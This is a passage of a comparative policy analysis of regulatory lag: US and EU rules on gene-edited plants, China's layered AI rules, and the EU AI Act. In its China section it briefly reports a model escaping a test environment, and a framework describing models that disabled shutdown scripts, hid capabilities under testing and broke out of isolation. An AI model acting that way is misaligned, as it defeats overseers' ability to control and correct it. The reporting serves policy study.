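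USDA conceded in May, in its *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026), that its rules "do not take clear notice of substantial advances in biotechnology" since the late 1980s. It asked whether it should keep separate rules for engineered organisms, because decades of assessments had not revealed a distinct set of plant-pest risks. The department has also drafted a smaller reform that would exempt some common laboratory organisms and plants that the EPA already regulates. Chemical Facility Security News' *APHIS Sends Biotechnology Efficiency IFR to OMB* (2026) reports that this draft reached the White House for review on 8 June.

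### One word in a European directive

The EU has had a dedicated law on genetically modified organisms (GMOs) since 1990. Directive 2001/18, which replaced the original in 2001, defines a GMO as an organism whose genes have been changed "in a way that does not occur naturally" through mating or the natural reshuffling of DNA. Anyone who wants to release or sell a GMO must first obtain an authorisation, which requires an assessment of its risks to health and the environment. The GMO must also be labelled, traced and monitored.

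An annex to the directive exempts certain techniques, one of them listed simply as "mutagenesis", which means altering an organism's genes without inserting foreign DNA. Plant breeders had done this for decades by exposing plants to radiation or chemicals and keeping any useful mutants. Gene editing can also alter genes without adding foreign DNA, so a literal reading of the annex seemed to exempt many edited plants from the whole regime.

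Confédération paysanne, a French union of small farmers, and eight other associations challenged this reading in March 2015. They wanted France to end its exemption for mutagenesis and ban certain herbicide-tolerant rape plants. They argued that targeted techniques could now produce the same kinds of crops as transgenesis, with the same risks. The French government replied that the risks came from how farmers used the crops, and that the new mutations resembled those produced naturally or by older methods. France's highest administrative court referred the dispute to the Court of Justice of the European Union (Case C-528/16).

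On 25 July 2018, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment of the Court* (2018) that organisms made by mutagenesis meet the definition of a GMO, because chemicals, radiation and genetic engineering all alter DNA in ways that do not occur naturally. Edited plants could therefore escape the directive's duties only if the exemption covered them.

The Court interpreted the exemption in light of recital 17 in the directive's preamble, which says the directive should not cover techniques with an established history of use in several applications and "a long safety record". The exemption therefore covered radiation and chemical treatment, but not techniques that had appeared or mostly developed since 2001.

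The Court also reasoned that extending the exemption to gene editing would undermine the directive's aim of protecting health and the environment, as well as the precautionary principle, which favours preventive action while risks remain uncertain. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Organisms obtained by mutagenesis are GMOs* (2018), editing can produce the same effects as inserting a foreign gene, and it can produce new varieties far faster than older mutagenesis. Its risks "might prove to be similar" to those of transgenesis.

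The Court made developers bear the uncertainty about edited plants, without finding that the plants were dangerous. The ruling was a defensible interpretation of the directive, and the legal scholars Ludwig Krämer and Tade Spranger had anticipated it in 2015. But it was a crude way to sort plants by risk. A variety that radiation had changed at random stayed exempt from the directive, although national governments could regulate it, while a variety with one small, deliberate edit needed full authorisation.

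Many scientists were dismayed. Stefan Jansson, a Swedish plant scientist who had been growing an edited cabbage, told *Nature*, "Yesterday it wasn't a GMO, and now it's a GMO", and wondered whether he had to remove it (EU Law Analysis, 2018).

### A new EU law for edited plants

National governments asked the European Commission for a study in November 2019, and the Commission published it in April 2021. In July 2023, the Commission proposed a separate regulation for plants made with "new genomic techniques". The term covers targeted mutagenesis, the kind of editing at issue in the court case, and cisgenesis, which adds genes from the same or a closely related species. The European Parliament and the national governments adopted Regulation 2026/1388 on 17 June 2026.

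The regulation divides these plants into two categories. Category 1 plants have a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. The European Commission's *Implementation Strategy* explains that once authorities verify this, the GMO rules no longer apply to the plants. Category 2 plants have more extensive changes and stay under the GMO rules, with some adaptations. Plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides can't enter category 1, according to *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*, Europe Sun's reprint of Parliament's press release.

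European lawmakers adopted much the same benchmark as the annulled American rule, about eighteen months after Donato criticised the USDA for taking the safety of conventional breeding for granted. One difference is that in Europe an authority must verify that a plant belongs in category 1, whereas American developers could decide for themselves that a plant was exempt.

The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will not apply until 17 July 2028. Until then, edited plants remain subject to the old GMO rules. Before the regulation applies, the European Commission has to adopt detailed rules on what information applicants must provide and how authorities will verify category 1 plants. Edited farm animals and microorganisms will stay under the old GMO rules even after 2028, because the reform covers only plants.

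This supports the prediction that when a comprehensive law fits some cases poorly, lawmakers will add special rules and keep the original structure. The EU kept the directive's broad definition of a GMO and created an exemption for one group of products.

### How long each side took

The table counts years from CRISPR's publication on 28 June 2012.

| Step | Date | Years after CRISPR |
|---|---|---|
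| USDA proposes rules that would cover edited plants by their traits | January 2017 | 4.6 |
| Court of Justice rules that the EU directive covers edited plants | July 2018 | 6.1 |
| USDA adopts the SECURE rule | May 2020 | 7.9 |
| SECURE takes full effect | October 2021 | 9.3 |
| European Commission proposes a separate regulation | July 2023 | 11.0 |
| US court annuls SECURE | December 2024 | 12.4 |
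| EU adopts the separate regulation | June 2026 | 14.0 |
| EU regulation applies | July 2028 | 16.1 |

After CRISPR, the United States took 4.6 years to produce a draft rule and 9.3 years to put fully binding rules in place. Penalties applied from the same point because the underlying statute already allowed them. These figures overstate how well the United States adapted, since the rule survived for only about three years after it took full effect. The USDA is again using a regulatory trigger from 1987, more than fourteen years after CRISPR.

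Europe's lag depends on how it is measured. The Court's ruling implies that the law covered edited plants from the start, a lag of zero, because the directive was already in force in 2012. However, companies and national authorities had to wait six years for a definitive answer on whether it applied. For rules designed for edited plants, the lag is 11 years to the draft and 16 years to binding duties.

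The American system left some products unreviewed, while the USDA reviewed some familiar crops repeatedly. The unreviewed products were not necessarily harmful, and the USDA's own assessments suggest that many of the plants it missed posed no unusual pest risk. It is easier to show that the European system covered too many products, because Europe's own lawmakers have now decided that some edited plants should be treated like conventional ones.

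It is less clear how much of this contrast comes from the choice between one broad law and several narrower ones. The directive incorporated the precautionary principle, and the Court relied on that principle where the wording was disputable. A broad law without it might not have covered the same plants. The narrow trigger in the United States was also a choice, because APHIS already had the authority to write a wider one.

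### How far the comparison applies to AI

Crops change more slowly than AI. A new variety can take years to breed and test, so a rule that comes nine years late may still cover the first few generations of a technology. ChatGPT is four years old, and its developers have already replaced the model behind it many times. If a legislature took as long to regulate AI as the EU took to regulate edited plants, it would be writing rules for systems no longer in use.

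Seeds are also physical goods. Inspectors can visit a field, and customs officers can stop a shipment, whereas a developer can change an AI model overnight for every user. The difference is smaller when a seed has only a small edit, which a laboratory may be unable to distinguish from a natural mutation unless it already knows what to look for. Living things can also spread after release, and the directive's preamble warns that the effects "may be irreversible". The same concern applies to AI models that anyone can download, since the developer can't recall the copies.

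The largest difference from AI law is prior approval. European law keeps a GMO off the market until authorities approve it, so unclear or overly broad rules mainly hurt plant breeders and the farmers who might have used their crops. Most AI laws let a company release a model without first obtaining a licence. When such a law is late or unclear, the product is usually already in use, and the public bears the risk until lawmakers respond. An overly broad definition is also less of a burden when companies must publish a safety plan than when they must wait years for permission, which weakens the case for applying Europe's experience with edited crops directly to AI.

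## China's separate rules for each new AI technology

Between March 2022 and July 2026, China brought into force five separate rules on particular AI products, none of which replaced an earlier one. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, is the main author and often issues rules jointly with other ministries.

### From news feeds to companion chatbots

The first rule took effect on 1 March 2022 and covered recommendation algorithms, which choose the posts and news stories each user sees. It also covered algorithms that set prices or assign work. According to the 2023 Carnegie Endowment comparison, providers had to avoid price discrimination and overly demanding workloads for delivery drivers. The rule came late, almost ten years after ByteDance began ranking news by algorithm in its app Toutiao in 2012.

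The deep synthesis rule took effect next, on 10 January 2023. It required consent from people whose face or voice the software manipulates, and it made providers label synthetic content and verify users' identities. The CAC had finished the text on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The rule's definition of deep synthesis included generated text and question-and-answer dialogue, so, read literally, it covered chatbots and bound their providers 41 days after ChatGPT's launch. But the drafters were mainly thinking of forged faces and voices, and the CAC soon wrote another rule for generative AI.

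China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023, 4.4 months after ChatGPT's launch. The final Interim Measures took effect on 15 August, 8.5 months after the launch, with duties on training data, content moderation and user complaints. Regulators could penalise violations from that day because the measures rely largely on penalties in existing statutes. The government softened the rules before they took effect. The draft would have made providers guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, while the final version requires them to take effective measures to improve the data.

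A labelling rule that took effect in September 2025 requires visible notices on AI-generated content and hidden marks in the files' metadata. The deep synthesis rule already required labelling, so the newer rule mostly specifies how to comply. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) names labelling as one of the main drivers of stricter enforcement in 2026.

The latest rule covers companion chatbots and other services that simulate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member. After every two hours of continuous use, they must remind users who show signs of dependence how long they have been talking. If a user appears suicidal, the provider must intervene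 and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The tracking service Digital Policy Alert dates the draft to 27 December 2025 and the final text to 10 April 2026.

| Subject of the rule | Draft | In force | Months from draft to force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 27 August 2021 | 1 March 2022 | 6.1 |
| Deep synthesis | 28 January 2022 | 10 January 2023 | 11.4 |
| Generative AI | 11 April 2023 | 15 August 2023 | 4.1 |
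| Labelling of AI content | 14 September 2024 | 1 September 2025 | 11.6 |
| Humanlike interaction | 27 December 2025 | 15 July 2026 | 6.6 |

Each rule took effect less than a year after its draft was published, and most of the delay came before the draft. Companion chatbots existed before ChatGPT, but even counting from ChatGPT's launch, the government took 37 months to publish draft rules for them and 43.5 months to bring the rules into force. The generative AI rules, which took effect 8.5 months after the launch, were China's fastest response and are a poor guide to its usual pace. Narrow rules let officials act quickly once they decide a product is a problem, but they can take years to decide that.

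### Why ministries can add rules quickly

Chinese ministries can issue "interim measures" without a vote in the National People's Congress, the national legislature, because statutes such as the Cybersecurity Law already give them the power to do so. Despite the name, the 2023 interim measures on generative AI have no expiry date and still apply.

The CAC also saves time by reusing procedures. The recommendation rule created a registry in which companies file details of their algorithms, such as the sources of their training data and possible security risks. The deep synthesis rule and later rules used the same registry. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, the draft on humanlike services largely built on existing requirements, including algorithm filing. A company that has already filed may only need to update its entry.

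Security assessments work similarly. A company must assess the risks and send a report to the provincial CAC office before it launches a humanlike service or adds a humanlike feature to an existing one. It must do so again when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Provincial offices review the reports every year and may order a new assessment or inspect a company that has failed to do one. App stores must check that a service has completed its assessment and filing before they list it, so private companies do part of the enforcement.

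Ministries can make rules quickly, but the fines they can set are limited. In 2021, the State Council, China's cabinet, capped the fines that ministries can normally create by rule at 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) where a violation harms people's life or health or endangers financial security. The fines for humanlike services match those caps, and would be negligible for ByteDance or Alibaba. Officials can also suspend new registrations or order a company to stop the service, which is a more serious threat.

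Higher penalties and broader powers generally require a statute. In October 2025, the legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law, effective 1 January 2026, and added a provision on AI. Xinhua's *China weighs draft amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025) describes the draft provision as supporting AI research and infrastructure and calling for better ethical standards, risk monitoring and safety regulation. The provision gives ministries a clearer legal basis for future AI rules, though it contains no detailed instructions for developers.

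The rules accumulate as the theory of layering predicts. A company that runs a companion app may have to comply with the rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis, generative AI, labelling and humanlike interaction. It may also fall under measures from March 2026 that require ethics committees for some AI work. These six sets of rules make 15 pairs that could conflict. But the shared registry reduces the work, and Latham & Watkins advise companies that already follow the earlier rules to concentrate on what is new, such as protecting minors and preventing emotional dependence, which suggests that much of their earlier compliance work still counts.

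### The comprehensive law planned since 2023

China has also been planning a general AI law, which the State Council included in its 2023 and 2024 legislative plans, but progress then seemed to stall. When the State Council published its agenda in May 2025, Trivium China's *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025) reported that the law had not moved up the list of priorities. The legal guide publisher Chambers describes a shift from a standalone statute towards working within existing law. Changhao's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals* found no meaningful news of the law in the legislature's committee reports for 2025 either.

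The government revived its plan for a comprehensive AI law in 2026, after the law had seemed shelved. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reports that the cabinet planned to accelerate comprehensive AI legislation. IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) reports that the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, promised in July to speed up the AI Law. Wang Ruomeng, an NDRC official, repeated the promise on 3 November. China still had no national statute devoted to AI when Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) covered Wang's announcement the next day.

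Wang described both a basic, comprehensive law that would draw on China's experience of governing AI so far and a set of narrower laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. If the government follows this plan, the comprehensive law will sit above the separate rules without replacing them. That would be consistent with the 2023 forecast that China's narrow rules might become the basis for a general law, although no official draft has yet shown how the two would fit together.

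The delay is some evidence that China's short lags come from narrow drafting and not just from central power. The same government that brought the generative AI rules into force in 8.5 months has spent about three and a half years planning a comprehensive law without publishing a draft. The comparison is imperfect because a statute has to pass through the legislature, while ministries can issue interim measures themselves. Officials may also have delayed the law to avoid burdening Chinese AI companies.

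### Guidelines on AI agents

On 8 May 2026, the CAC, the NDRC and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents*. This was China's first national policy specifically on agents, and it came 18.5 months after Anthropic released computer use. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* contains a full translation.

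The ministries used the Opinions to promote agents as well as regulate them. Only ten of the 38 numbered items come under the heading of security. Another 19 describe places where the government wants companies to use agents, from factories and farms to courts and hospitals. The document is part of a wider plan called "AI Plus", which aims for more than 70% adoption of agents, new smart devices and similar applications by 2027.

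Item 6 distinguishes decisions that only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions the agent may make on its own. The user keeps the right to know about the agent's own decisions and has the final say over them. As a hypothetical example, an agent that books travel might search for flights by itself but need permission to pay for one. The Opinions call for the boundaries between these categories to be defined, but they do not assign payments, file deletion or any other action to a category.

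Item 11 sorts agents by where companies use them. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the CAC and the relevant sector regulator are to decide which uses to allow. They can then apply measures such as filing, testing and product recalls. For lower-risk uses, such as entertainment and office work, the Opinions rely on self-assessment, reporting, oversight by platforms and industry self-regulation. Geopolitechs expects stricter requirements for agents that assess loans, assist with medical diagnosis or help officials approve applications. The Opinions do not list the sensitive sectors or explain how a company would recall an agent.

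Some secondary accounts describe the Opinions as enforceable from 15 July 2026. That is the date on which the humanlike-interaction measures took effect, and the text of the Opinions points the other way:

- They have no commencement date, no fines and no section on violations.
- Item 5 calls for faster research into regulations on agents, which implies that those regulations do not yet exist.
- Item 11 says that officials will carry out filing, testing and recalls "in accordance with laws, regulations, regulatory requirements, and security standards". The power to do so has to come from those other sources.

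The Opinions are best understood as instructions to government departments and a signal to companies. A company cannot be fined solely for breaching them. Official statements fit this reading. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls the document "guidelines", and, asked by reporters what would happen next, a CAC official said the ministries would improve supporting policies.

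News reports often make the guidelines sound stricter than they are. AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters story, says the guidelines require developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by agents. The translated text presents this as a goal for new security tools, in an item about improving the software used to build agents.

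On 26 June, seven weeks after the Opinions, China's market regulator began to fill in the technical detail by publishing a national standard for connecting agents to one another. The standard includes a unified system of digital identities, according to *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026). But more than two years after computer use appeared, China still has no binding rule specifically for agents. Existing rules on generative AI can cover an agent offered to the public, although their drafters were mainly concerned with generated content.

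### Why Doubao and Qwen removed their custom agents

In early July 2026, two of China's most popular AI apps said they would remove features they called agents. ByteDance's Doubao told users on 3 July that its agents would go offline on 15 July, the day the humanlike-interaction measures took effect. A day later, Alibaba's Qwen said it would disable "humanlike interactive agents" and user-created agents on 10 July, then withdraw its wider agent functions on 15 July. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reports both notices.

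These "agent" features let people turn a general chatbot into a named assistant, tutor, role-playing character or companion with a fixed personality and tone. The word "agent" causes some confusion because many of these were closer to chatbots with a persona than to systems that act through outside tools.

The measures exempt customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research if the service does not involve sustained emotional interaction. A custom agent that drafted reports or explained algebra should therefore have been allowed to continue, but both companies withdrew the whole feature.

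Doubao attributed the decision to "product function adjustments" and did not mention the law. Press coverage of Qwen's notice gives no reason, though the phrase "humanlike interactive agents" closely matches the name of the new rule. In *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026), internet commentator Liu Dingding suggested that the companies may have wanted to prevent other people from misusing the agents and to spend less on a feature that earned little money.

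The rule plausibly explains why even exempt agents disappeared. Users could create agents themselves, and a tutor with a name and a warm manner may gradually become a companion. To keep only the exempt agents, a company would have had to review every agent and monitor its behavior. If it kept any of the others, it would have needed age checks, a version for minors, emergency procedures and a security assessment. Removing the feature was simpler, especially for apps whose main product is a general chatbot.

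The commercial explanation is also credible. Ma and Zhang's newspaper, the state-run *Global Times*, had reported in June that ByteDance was launching paid Doubao plans with agent capabilities. ByteDance may have wanted to move users from free characters to these paid tools. The dates match, so the rule probably influenced the timing, but the companies might have dropped the feature anyway.

If the rule was the main cause, it had wider effects than the government intended when it drafted the rule narrowly to address emotional dependence. Some users lost study aids and work tools that the text deliberately protected. Others lost companions they had talked to for a long time, and some of them complained on the social network Weibo. The rule also changed companies' behaviour before anyone could enforce it, so measuring the lag up to its start date makes it seem slightly slower to work than it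 was.

### Models that the public never uses

The clearest definitional gap in China's rules is AI that a company develops or uses only internally. The 2023 measures on generative AI do not apply to organisations that develop or use the technology without offering a service to the public in China. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* reports that the draft on humanlike services also left out in-house use and products for overseas users. Latham & Watkins expect the final measures to exclude internal use and research as well.

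This boundary makes sense for rules about harmful content or emotional dependence, since an unreleased model cannot mislead or addict the public. It makes less sense for frontier risks, because a developer's most capable model is often unreleased, and a model can cause damage during testing. AsiaOne reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute in August 2026. A rule that takes effect when a company offers a service to the public would come too late for an accident of that kind.

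China's government has described these dangers in detail, but mainly in a non-binding document. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, publishes an *AI Safety Governance Framework* under the CAC's guidance and has revised it every September since 2024. The first version said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence, along with a principle of preventing loss of control. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that the framework also covers the risk of AI helping people build weapons of mass destruction.

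TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats some of these dangers as having already occurred. It describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, others that hid their abilities when they detected a test, and others that broke out of isolation and entered real outside systems to improve their test scores. The new version has a separate appendix on managing agent risks and warns that AI may be starting to accelerate its own improvement.

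The framework tracks the technology each year, so it adapts faster than any of China's binding rules. But it is not mandatory, as law professor Wen Yuheng confirms in an interview in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). On catastrophic risks, the framework calls for research into guidelines that countries or experts could agree on. The interim measures described above do not fill the gap, because none sets a computation threshold for frontier models or requires developers to assess catastrophic risks.

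One reason may be that many Chinese experts have considered such scenarios exaggerated. According to Geopolitechs, they argue that the scenarios assume agents with unlimited resources and permissions, whereas in practice people can limit an agent's computing power, spending and access, or switch it off. These safeguards are sensible, but Framework 3.0 weakens the argument by describing models that interfered with their own shutdown and models that escaped limits on their access.

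Another reason is economic. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes China as trying to advance frontier safety without heavy-handed regulation, which makes good safety testing especially important. It also notes that the science of measuring AI risks is still immature in China, as elsewhere. A mandatory test would be hard to write well, and a weak one could give false reassurance.

### Filling the gaps with official discretion

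China's officials may not need a precise rule for every danger. The vague wording of the early rules, noted in the 2023 Carnegie comparison, gives them wide discretion, and the newer measures give them similar discretion. A provider of humanlike services must carry out a security assessment whenever risks may affect national security or the public interest, or in other circumstances the CAC specifies. After a security incident, officials can call in the company's legal representative or head and require corrections.

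Non-binding documents can influence how officials use this power. Wen says regulators may follow Framework 3.0 when they manage the risks of AI products, so a company that ignores it takes a risk even though no law requires compliance. President Xi Jinping also sent a strong political signal in July 2026 when he said that AI should "always remain under human control". If a Chinese chatbot began to help with cyberattacks, officials would probably not wait for new measures before intervening.

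The authorities can also use existing powers to deal with a new product on a large scale. On 26 June 2026, before the humanlike-interaction measures took effect, Shanghai's internet regulator announced the removal of more than 14,000 custom agents from platforms. Ma and Zhang list problems on such platforms, including agents impersonating official bodies, vulgar role-play, sports gambling and the unauthorised collection of personal data.

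In all these examples, officials could see the service. Discretion is much less useful when a risky model exists only inside a laboratory, because no filing or app-store check would reveal it to the CAC. Officials would also need staff who could recognise a dangerous capability before it caused harm. China's published enforcement has concentrated on labels, content and consumer apps, so it gives little evidence of how well the same powers would work against frontier risks.

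China's security minister, Chen Yixin, does not seem satisfied with the current arrangements. In September 2026, he called for quickly creating a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported the call under a subheading about technology outpacing existing laws.

Discretion also creates uncertainty for companies, which cannot tell from a rule's text what officials will demand, or whether guidance that is voluntary today will be used to judge their conduct after an accident. Large companies, presumably including ByteDance and Alibaba, can ask regulators informally and withstand the loss of a feature. A start-up whose only product is a custom tutor has more to lose from a wrong guess, even if the written exemption appears to cover it.

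## The EU AI Act and its first revision

China is still planning its comprehensive AI law, while the EU's AI Act has been in force since August 2024. EU lawmakers have had to adapt the Act twice. They added a chapter on general-purpose models while it was still a draft, and in 2026 they amended the law, largely to postpone duties that neither companies nor regulators were ready for.

Most of the Act sorts AI systems by what people use them for. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview page, describes four levels of risk. The highest covers banned practices, such as social scoring and scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases. The next covers high-risk uses, including sorting CVs, marking exams and deciding who can have a loan. Companies must keep technical documentation for these high-risk systems and make sure people can oversee them. Chatbots and synthetic media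 have lighter transparency duties, and most other software has none.

The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. Developers must document their models, publish a summary of the training content and comply with European copyright law. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks".

### How general-purpose models entered the Act

The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 attached duties to a system's intended purpose, which left no clear place for general-purpose models.

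Slovenia, which was chairing negotiations among national governments in the Council of the EU, suggested leaving general-purpose AI systems out of the Act. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) quotes Slovenia's November 2021 text, under which these systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose". Duties would begin only when somebody used one in a high-risk application. The burden would then have fallen on, for example, a company selling a hiring tool, which might know very little about the model inside it.

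France reversed this after taking over the Council presidency. On 17 May 2022, officials discussed a French text that defined general-purpose systems, including open-source ones, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. National governments settled their common position on 18 November, twelve days before ChatGPT's launch, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations*. Ministers formally adopted it on 6 December. So European governments noticed general-purpose AI before the public did, but treated it mainly as a component of high-risk products.

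The European Parliament went further after ChatGPT's release. Its position of 14 June 2023 put duties directly on the developers of "foundation models", regardless of how their customers used them. This idea nearly failed in the final negotiations. Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* reported that, at the end of November 2023, France, Germany and Italy did not support the approach to these models proposed by Spain, which then held the Council presidency.

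The European Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (6 December 2023) would have exempted models with openly published weights from most of the new duties. Negotiators reached a deal that month. Under the final Act, open models can be exempt from some of the documentation duties, but those with systemic risk must still meet the safety duties.

The new chapter also needed a new regulator. National authorities could supervise AI systems sold in their own countries, but according to a Council of the EU note from the negotiations, rules on models would require "a new more centralised system of oversight and enforcement". The Commission set up the AI Office for this in January 2024.

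### The lag on general-purpose models

The table counts months from ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022.

| Step | Date | Months after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament proposes duties on developers of foundation models | 14 June 2023 | 6.5 |
| Negotiators agree on the general-purpose chapter | December 2023 | 12 |
| The Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 20 |
| Duties on general-purpose models apply | 2 August 2025 | 32 |
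| The Commission can fine developers of these models | 2 August 2026 | 44 |

The first figure is open to dispute. Treating the French text of May 2022 as the first draft would make the lag to a draft negative, since it came six months before ChatGPT. Parliament's position is the fairer choice because it was closer to what became law, with duties that apply to the model itself, even without a high-risk use.

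Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, which is 56 months after ChatGPT's release. Developers replace their models often, and new models get no such grace period, so this exception matters less than it appears to.

China's measures on generative AI took 8.5 months to become binding and enforceable. The EU took almost four times as long to impose duties and five times as long to back them with fines. However, the two sets of rules address different risks. The European Commission lists loss of control over a model among the systemic risks that developers must assess, while China has no binding rule on such frontier risks.

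Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, describe the Act's approach to general-purpose AI as a shift from reactive to proactive governance, though they doubt that it is enforceable and future-proof. The drafting history looks reactive, since the chapter on general-purpose AI took its final form only after ChatGPT's release. But once in force, the chapter has an advantage over a rule on one product, because it applies to each new model on release, before anyone knows what people will use it for.

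### When a model has systemic risk

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train it. The developer must then notify the Commission, but can argue that the model poses no such risk.

A common estimate of training computation is:

operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text would need:

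6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

This is 3.6 times the EU threshold, so the presumption applies. California's SB 53 would not cover the same model, because its threshold of 10^26 is almost three times the model's total. Trained on the same amount of text, a model would cross the EU threshold at about 111 billion parameters.

To help decide whether a model is general-purpose, the Commission's guidelines combine a lower figure, 10^23 operations, with the ability to generate language, or to produce images or video from text. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens reaches that figure with only about 1.1 billion parameters, so the basic duties can apply to quite small models.

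The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 FLOP threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. According to *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*, the criteria include the model's size, its benchmark results and how widely people use it in the EU. This could cover a model like o1-mini, which the threshold alone would miss.

Critics disagree about what is wrong with the threshold. An industry group quoted by Euronews (2025) called it "outdated" and wanted it raised. As companies spend more on training, a fixed number covers more models, including some no longer near the frontier. Legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), objects that only a few frontier developers can tell with confidence whether a model crosses the threshold. Her objection is less serious for a small developer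 far below 10^25, which doesn't need a precise count, than for a company that modifies somebody else's model without knowing how much computation went into the original.

### Updating the Act without a new statute

The Commission can change parts of the Act through delegated acts, including the 10^25 threshold, the criteria for systemic risk and the list of high-risk uses. Under the amended text in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a delegated act takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period that either can extend by three more. The Commission's powers to adopt these acts last for five years and renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes renewal.

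The Commission has barely used this flexibility, which California's lawmakers removed from SB 53. The threshold was still 10^25 when Raposo wrote in September 2026, and there is no sign that the Commission has added a high-risk use. It can add high-risk uses only in areas already on the Act's list, such as employment or education, so an entirely new area would require legislation. It also cannot add a banned practice by delegated act.

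Guidelines have been much quicker. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) appeared on 18 July 2025, fifteen days before the duties began. The law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft and final versions, *EU Commission* (2025), shows that the draft proposed a threshold of 10^22 operations for general-purpose models. The Commission raised the threshold tenfold within months, without a vote in Parliament.

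Guidelines on high-risk systems took longer. The Act required them by 2 February 2026, but the Commission published only a draft, and not until 19 May. Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Act Update* how the draft would separate high-risk systems from others. Software that writes job descriptions could count as high-risk recruitment software, while software that allocates office space would not. In a lift, software that monitors cable wear would be a safety component, but software that decides the order of stops would not. Such examples help companies considerably, but guidelines are not strictly binding, and a court could reject the Commission's interpretation.

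The Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments for developers of general-purpose models, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. It details duties that the Act states only in general terms. The Act required a code by 2 May 2025, but the Commission published it on 10 July, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* (2025). Developers then had 23 days before their duties applied.

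A developer can follow the code or show that it complies in another way, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The code is easier to revise than the statute, but signing it does not create a legal presumption of compliance. In 2026, lawmakers also removed the Commission's power to approve the code through a binding implementing act. They considered this approval unnecessary because codes have "limited legal effect".

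Harmonised standards do create that presumption. These are technical specifications from Europe's standards bodies, and a company that follows them can presume that it meets the corresponding legal duties. They have also been the slowest part of the system. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, traces the delay:

- The Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed it.
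- In June 2025, the Commission extended the deadline to August. They missed that too.
- The first standard, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems, appeared in October 2026. The others were still in development.

The first standard took about 41 months. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models and instead pointed developers to the Code of Practice. In 2023, O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan worried that industry-led bodies might produce weak standards, but so far delay has been the greater problem. Raposo thinks part of the difficulty comes from the Act's breadth, because a standard that works in healthcare may be almost meaningless in policing or education.

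The Commission has adapted fastest through non-binding documents such as guidelines. These are useful because developers want to know how their regulator interprets the law. But a developer willing to argue with the Commission can ignore a guideline, unlike a new threshold.

### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the Act as part of a package of changes to EU digital law. The Act's duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. To change that date in time, lawmakers split the AI amendments from the rest of the package and fast-tracked them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026).

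Parliament approved the revision, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 16 June 2026, and the Council adopted it on 29 June, according to a footnote in the regulation. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the resolution that Parliament passed, confirms the first date, and the voting record of the Council of the EU (2026) confirms the second. The European Parliament briefing incorrectly gives the adoption date as 29 May. The regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

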